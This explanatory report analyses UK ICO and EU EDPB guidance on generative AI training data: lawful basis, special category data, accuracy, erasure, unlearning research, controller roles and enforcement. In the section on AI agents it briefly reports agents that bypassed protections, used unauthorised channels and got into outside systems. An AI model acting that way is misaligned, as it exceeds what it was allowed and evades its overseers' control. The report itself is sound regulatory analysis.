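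Developers and some law firms raised a more basic objection, that a general-purpose model has no specific purpose during training because its users will decide what to do with it. Some civil society respondents also thought it impossible to define one, which would mean that the training breaches the principle. Neither side is entirely right, because a developer can say what kinds of output the model will produce, which uses it foresees, which it forbids and whether it will sell access. This description need not rule out every other use, which partly addresses financial firms' fear that developers would dictate how they could use a model.

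The objection is stronger on necessity. If a model is meant to write about any subject, almost any text could help to train it, so the stated purpose rules out very little. The ICO says purposes must be specific enough for a meaningful assessment of necessity, but it has not published an example that meets this standard for a general-purpose model. Respondents on all sides asked for examples, and the ICO said it would consider them for the next version of the core guidance. Some developers have since written more detailed statements. Anthropic, for instance, now explains its separate purposes in its privacy policy for non-users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

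### Arguments that the ICO rejected

Many developers told the ICO that they did not intend to process personal data and that any they collected was incidental. The ICO replied that the law applies whether or not the processing is intentional. It also rejected the argument that data protection law should not complicate AI development, saying that there is no "AI exemption".

Other developers focus on removing "personally identifiable information", a narrower category than personal data in UK law. Deleting the woman's name from her post, for example, may not be enough if she also mentions her village and the prize she won there for her dahlias. People also don't reasonably expect a practice just because it is common in the industry. The ICO considers this especially important when a developer uses data that someone provided years earlier for a different purpose.

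A few respondents compared themselves to search engines, which also crawl the web without asking, and argued that court decisions about search engines should apply to AI training. The ICO accepts that the collection is similar but says that a search engine indexes and ranks existing information, while a generative model combines it into something new. It also says that search engines let people have results about them removed, which AI developers make difficult. The ICO concluded that the reasoning in those cases "may not be applicable", which discourages developers from relying on it but does not rule it out.

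### How the European board's approach compares

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considered the same questions under the EU's version of the GDPR in Opinion 28/2024. The Irish regulator had asked the board for guidance, as RPC's *Developing responsible GenAI* notes, and the board adopted the opinion a week after the ICO's consultation response. The board's guidance does not bind the ICO, but a developer that operates in both markets has to take account of the guidance from both bodies. The opinion gives examples of interests that may be legitimate, such as developing a conversational assistant or detecting fraud. It also warns that scraping without sufficient safeguards can have significant effects on people.

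The EDPB went into more detail in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July 2026 on which it took comments until 30 October. Like the ICO, it considers consent impractical and expects private developers to rely mostly on legitimate interests. It is less demanding than the ICO about purpose. If a developer has not yet decided how people will use a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends at least stating whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

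To assess necessity, the ICO asks developers why they cannot use an alternative to scraped data, while the EDPB focuses on reducing how much they scrape. The EDPB wants developers to set precise collection criteria, filter out details such as phone numbers and avoid sites used mainly by children. It also wants them to exclude sites whose operators object to scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid.

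In the board's examples, users of a freely accessible platform can reasonably expect developers to use their posts if the platform allows scraping and tells them it may happen, but not if it prohibits scraping and blocks crawlers. A developer that collects forum posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, can publish a notice instead of contacting every author. A developer that takes recent discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, should inform them individually.

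The EDPB also describes a developer that would generally pass the balancing test. The developer trains a text model only on freely accessible content that the people concerned have clearly made public themselves. It respects copyright objections, names its sources, helps people exercise their rights and takes steps to stop the model from memorising and repeating personal data. A company that builds a voice generator from public recordings without any extra protection would fail the test.

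The ICO's chapter on lawful basis has no comparable example of a developer that passes, so the board's draft is more useful to someone planning a dataset. But the standard is strict. News articles, for instance, contain a lot of information that the people it describes did not publish themselves.

### Special category data

The developer also needs an article 9 condition to use the information about the woman's back operation. The ICO did not focus on this in its first call for evidence, but civil society groups and others told it they could not see how training could ever meet such a condition. The closest condition covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It may apply to the woman's own post, but not to a neighbour's reply asking how her back is healing, and a developer cannot reliably separate the two across billions of pages.

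The ICO says the developer's intentions don't affect whether article 9 applies, except when someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the developer does not intend to infer it. In that case, article 9 does not apply. This exception could cover a surname that hints at a person's ethnicity, but not an explicit statement about an operation.

The EDPB suggests a possible way out, based on the search engine comparison that the ICO warned against. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing special category data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine has to check a result when someone asks for its removal. The board thinks this reasoning could extend to AI training if four conditions are met:

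- The processing is similar in relevant ways to that of a search engine.
- The developer collects special category data only incidentally and not on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the scraped material contains such data.
- The developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

Under those measures, the developer must filter sources before collection, delete special category data as soon as it finds any, test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, and monitor and filter the model's output. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the board with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily remove it from a model, but argues that the board's requirements do not always reflect those limits.

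The first condition is also doubtful. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. An output filter may stop the model from mentioning the woman's operation, but it does not delete what the model learned from her post. The ICO's distinction between search engines and generative models is a serious objection to the board's proposal, though it does not offer UK developers an alternative.

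The ICO's expectations for developers, published on 8 October 2026, cover five topics, including special category data. The Bird & Bird lawyer Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that UK and EU guidance broadly agree but differ on special category data. Jameson calls it "a known problem without a solution" because no article 9 condition fits model development neatly. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO acknowledged in its report that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance more generally and said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government.

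*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO told developers a fix will need industry, regulators and ministers to work together. Until there is a fix, a developer that processes health data without an article 9 condition is breaking the law even if it passes the legitimate interests test. The ICO has so far sought commitments from most of the large developers it supervises instead of ordering them to stop training.

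## Who answers for a generative model's errors and for people's rights over their data?

A developer with a lawful basis for training still has to deal with a finished model that may produce false statements about people, or repeat true ones that they want removed. The ICO covered these problems in the last three chapters of its 2024 consultation. Of the positions it took there, it later revised only the one on people's rights.

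### When outputs have to be accurate

A generative model produces text that is likely given its training, and nobody checks the text before the user sees it. In March 2025 the European privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection regulator about an answer that ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen when he asked about himself. The answer combined a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence with his real home town and the correct number of children.

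The accuracy the ICO expects of a model's outputs depends on what people will use the model for, so not every output has to be correct. According to its chapter on accuracy, a game designer who wants ideas for storylines does not need accurate outputs, even if a storyline attaches invented facts to a real person. A company that summarises customer complaints needs each summary to reflect the complaint, which is statistical accuracy, and to be right about the customer, as the accuracy principle requires. *The Law and AI*, an account of the outcome by the law firm Edwin Coe, also distinguishes models that people rely on for facts from models they use for inspiration.

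A public chatbot fits neither case neatly, since people use it both to write limericks and to find out about a neighbour. The ICO therefore expects developers to know whether the statements about people in their training data are current facts, old facts, opinions, inferences or text that another model generated. They should also know how this affects the outputs and how often the outputs are wrong, and pass that information on. Edwin Coe mentions labels and confidence scores as ways to do so. Simmons & Simmons' *ICO Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* adds watermarks, but labels and watermarks show only that a machine wrote a text, not whether it is true.

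Measuring a model's errors requires verified answers, called "ground truth", to compare its outputs with. Nobody has verified the contents of billions of web pages, and some statements about people, such as that someone was a poor manager, have no agreed answer. This makes it hard to give one error rate for a general-purpose model. The ICO acknowledged the limits on verifying data, according to Simmons & Simmons, but kept its position.

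The difficulty is much smaller for a particular use than for a model in general. The company in the ICO's example could ask staff to compare 500 summaries with the original complaints. If 20 summaries contained an error about the customer, the error rate would be 4%, and a company with 10,000 complaints a month could expect about 400 faulty summaries. The company could then decide whether someone must read every summary before acting on it.

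None of this helps Holmen much. The danger for him was that someone else would believe the chatbot's answer. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes does not correct the false statement about him, so he needed a way to have it removed.

### Following one erasure request

Suppose the woman who mentioned her back operation on a gardening forum wants a developer to erase her data. She first has to find out that the developer has it. Article 14(5)(b) of the UK GDPR excused a developer from contacting people individually if that was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which may well be true for billions of scraped pages. The developer still had to publish the information and protect people's rights in other ways. The 2025 Act moved this exception elsewhere in article 14 and made the number of people and the age of the data relevant to it. The exception covers only the duty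 to inform people, so the developer can't use it to refuse her request.

Her right to erasure applies only in some circumstances, such as when the developer used her data unlawfully, or when she objects and the developer has no overriding grounds to continue using it.

The developer then has to find her post in the training set. It may be unable to tell her from other people with the same name, and article 11 excuses a controller from fulfilling several rights, including access and erasure, if it cannot identify the person. The ICO accepts that article 11 may be somewhat relevant to generative AI, but a developer must demonstrate that it cannot identify people and must let them supply details that would identify them. If the woman sends the web address and wording of her post, the developer can search for it. Article 11 does not affect her right to object.

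Deleting her post from the training set is fairly easy, and the developer can stop its crawler from collecting the page again. But neither step changes the model it has already trained. That model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that were adjusted during training, and no single parameter contains the post.

The ICO disagrees with developers who told it that their models do not "store" personal data. It has said since 2020 that models can contain personal data. In December 2024 it added that generative models may hold training data in a form that allows someone to retrieve it, though it wanted more research on when this happens. Hamburg's data protection authority took a view similar to the developers' in a 2024 discussion paper on language models. If that view is right, a person has nothing to erase from the model itself. The European Data Protection Board decided, also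 in December 2024, that regulators must judge each model individually, and that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

The ICO's concern has since grown. Poireault writes that in October 2026 it pointed to increasing reports that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords. Such reports refute the general claim that models hold no personal data, but they do not prove that a particular model holds the woman's post. Models memorise text most readily when it appears many times in the training data, and hers may appear only once.

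The surest remedy would be to retrain the model without her post. Developers call this impractical because training a large model takes weeks or months and can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and new requests keep arriving. Many prefer an output filter, which checks the model's answers and blocks any that mention her.

The ICO says that filters may not be enough, because the data stays in the model. A filter for a person's name would also miss an answer that described them by their village and their prize dahlias. Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A developer that publishes its model for download cannot make other people use a filter.

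The ICO's revised position on rights puts more weight on design. Controllers must build systems that apply the data protection principles from the start, so that they are better able to handle requests later. This is sensible advice for the next model, but it does little to help the woman with the current one.

### Can a trained model forget?

Machine unlearning aims to adjust a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen material. Researchers have explored it as an alternative to retraining that needs less computation, but the results so far give regulators reason for caution.

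Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. With methods designed to protect general performance, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the same models to four bits per parameter. They think unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding cancelled the changes. A developer could therefore test a model, find the woman's post gone, and then bring it back by releasing a compressed version.

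A more durable method exists, but it requires a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), applied an unlearning method to a model, added random noise to its parameters, and then trained the noisy model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model without the noise. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The experiments removed broad language and arithmetic abilities from small models, which is a different task from removing one person's details from a large model.

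Developers are therefore right that they cannot retrain a model for every request. That is a weaker objection to collecting requests and applying them to the next model, since the large developers replace their models regularly anyway. Even then, the woman's data would remain in the old model until its developer withdrew it.

### A bank and its supplier

The woman at least knows which company to ask when a developer runs its own chatbot. The answer is less clear when another organisation builds a service on the developer's model. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* works through an arrangement in which a developer fine-tunes its model for a business customer, which means training it further on that customer's data. If the customer is a bank that wants an assistant for its account holders, the developer's role changes from one step to the next:

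| Step | Developer's role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It collects data and trains the base model | Controller | It alone decides why and how |
| The bank sends it account holders' data for fine-tuning | Most likely a processor | It acts for the bank, provided that the bank can verify its guarantees |
| It fine-tunes the model and runs it for the bank | Processor or joint controller | This depends on whether the bank has real influence over the main decisions |
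| It wants to train its base model on account holders' questions | Separate controller | This is a new purpose, and the bank has to agree to share the data |

The ICO thinks the developer and deployer will often be joint controllers at the third step, particularly with "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect or fundamentally change. The developer has already chosen the training data, the model's architecture and the settings that govern how it learns. Those choices partly determine how the assistant handles account holders' data, including how often it is wrong and whether it favours some groups. If the bank can't understand or change those choices, the ICO doubts that the bank alone controls the processing. It tells deployers either to get the information they need from the developer or to recognise that the developer controls part of the processing.

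A company that downloads an open model and modifies it on its own computers will probably be a separate controller from the original developer. The developer remains responsible for publishing any personal data in the model, and cannot recall that data once it is published. If the developer cannot remove or anonymise the data, the ICO advises it to restrict access.

Developers commonly sell business access under contracts that make them processors. This benefits them because a processor does not need its own lawful basis for the bank's use of the data, and it helps the bank answer requests rather than answering them itself. If the developer and the bank were joint controllers, account holders could exercise their rights against either, and each could be liable for the whole of any damage for which it was responsible. The arrangement also suits many customers, who want an assurance that the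 supplier will use their data only as they instruct.

The ICO's argument is weakest where it moves from the bank's lack of control to the developer's joint control. Banks also run other software they cannot inspect, and its makers do not become joint controllers just because the code is secret. To be a joint controller, the developer has to help decide why and how the account holders' data is used. It does not obviously do so if the bank chooses the task, supplies the records and can switch the assistant off. But the ICO is right that a contract cannot settle who is a controller, and that a bank which knows nothing about the model's training cannot properly assess the risks to its account holders.

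### The complaint about Meta

The effect of these positions depends on whether the ICO enforces them. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO asked it to. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, complained to the ICO in July. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest that outweighed users' rights, had described its purposes too vaguely, and should ask people to opt in instead of leaving them to object.

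Meta resumed the plan in September 2024 with a simpler objection form and more time to object. The ICO said it would monitor the situation, that it had not given regulatory approval, and that Meta had to demonstrate its own compliance. The Open Rights Group saw this as part of a wider enforcement gap. In November 2025 it co-ordinated a letter to a House of Commons committee in which 73 academics, lawyers and organisations described a collapse in the ICO's enforcement and called for an inquiry. The ICO replied that it has a range of powers and chooses among them according to the problem.

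In *Millions of UK AI users* (January 2026), the ICO defended this approach by citing its results. It credited its work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including better transparency and security, and with stopping some processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations. It also said that the estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI would benefit. That figure counts AI users, so it measures the possible reach of the changes, not their effect.

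The critics have a point about Meta, because the ICO did not publicly decide whether the training was lawful, which was the subject of the complaint. But its informal pressure produced a pause and a better form within three months, and a formal case could have taken much longer.

### Ten developers make commitments

In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Stan reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that 10 of them had made or committed to changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

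Some of the changes that the ten companies have "made, or committed to make" are already in place, while others are only promised. Anthropic has introduced a new privacy policy for non-users. Apple has promised to add its purposes for using training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its written assessment of legitimate interests, according to Privacy Laws & Business. Overall, the companies' changes and promises concern clearer information, better ways to exercise rights and stricter checks on safeguards. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies deliver.

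The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation, which was still under way in October. Poireault reports that the investigation covers how X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company process personal data in relation to Grok, and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. The ICO has kept the investigation separate from its work with the other ten companies, and said it would intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm.

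The ICO admitted on the same day that current training practices make compliance technically difficult, including compliance with the duty to build data protection into a system's design. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, gives removing someone's details from a trained model as an example of a problem that the ICO accepts is still unsolved. The ICO expects privacy technology to improve.

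This helps to explain why the commitments are mostly about information and procedures. Developers can write clearer privacy notices, but they have no proven and affordable way to remove one person's data from a large model. If the ICO ordered a developer to do so, the developer might have to withdraw the model. The concession also weakens the ICO's bargaining position, because a developer that says it cannot comply in full can now cite the regulator's own words.

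### AI agents

AI agents make responsibility even harder to divide. An agent might read a customer's email, look up the account, change the record and send a reply, choosing each step itself. In a January 2026 report, the ICO said that this autonomy does not reduce anyone's legal duties. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the ICO as saying that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Organisations can still decide what an agent may do and what information it may see, and the ICO expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future.

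The ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, a chapter of that report, sets a minimum standard that agents "must never take actions that break the law". The ICO also invited companies to develop compliant agents in its Regulatory Sandbox, where it advises on new products. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the ICO presented the report as early-stage thinking.

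By October the ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. It cited reports of agents that bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

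That does not make clear whose compliance he means. Heaton, a technology adviser, tells businesses that they, rather than the company that built it, are mostly responsible for an agent. This is a prudent assumption for a small firm, but it is hard to reconcile with the ICO's view that the developer of a closed model is often a joint controller. A firm chooses whether to let an agent read its whole customer database, but if the agent gets round a restriction the firm set, the cause may be training that only the developer controls.

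In a call for evidence that closed on 20 November, the ICO asked developers, deployers and outside experts how organisations are managing these risks. It will also use the answers to develop its planned guidance on agents.
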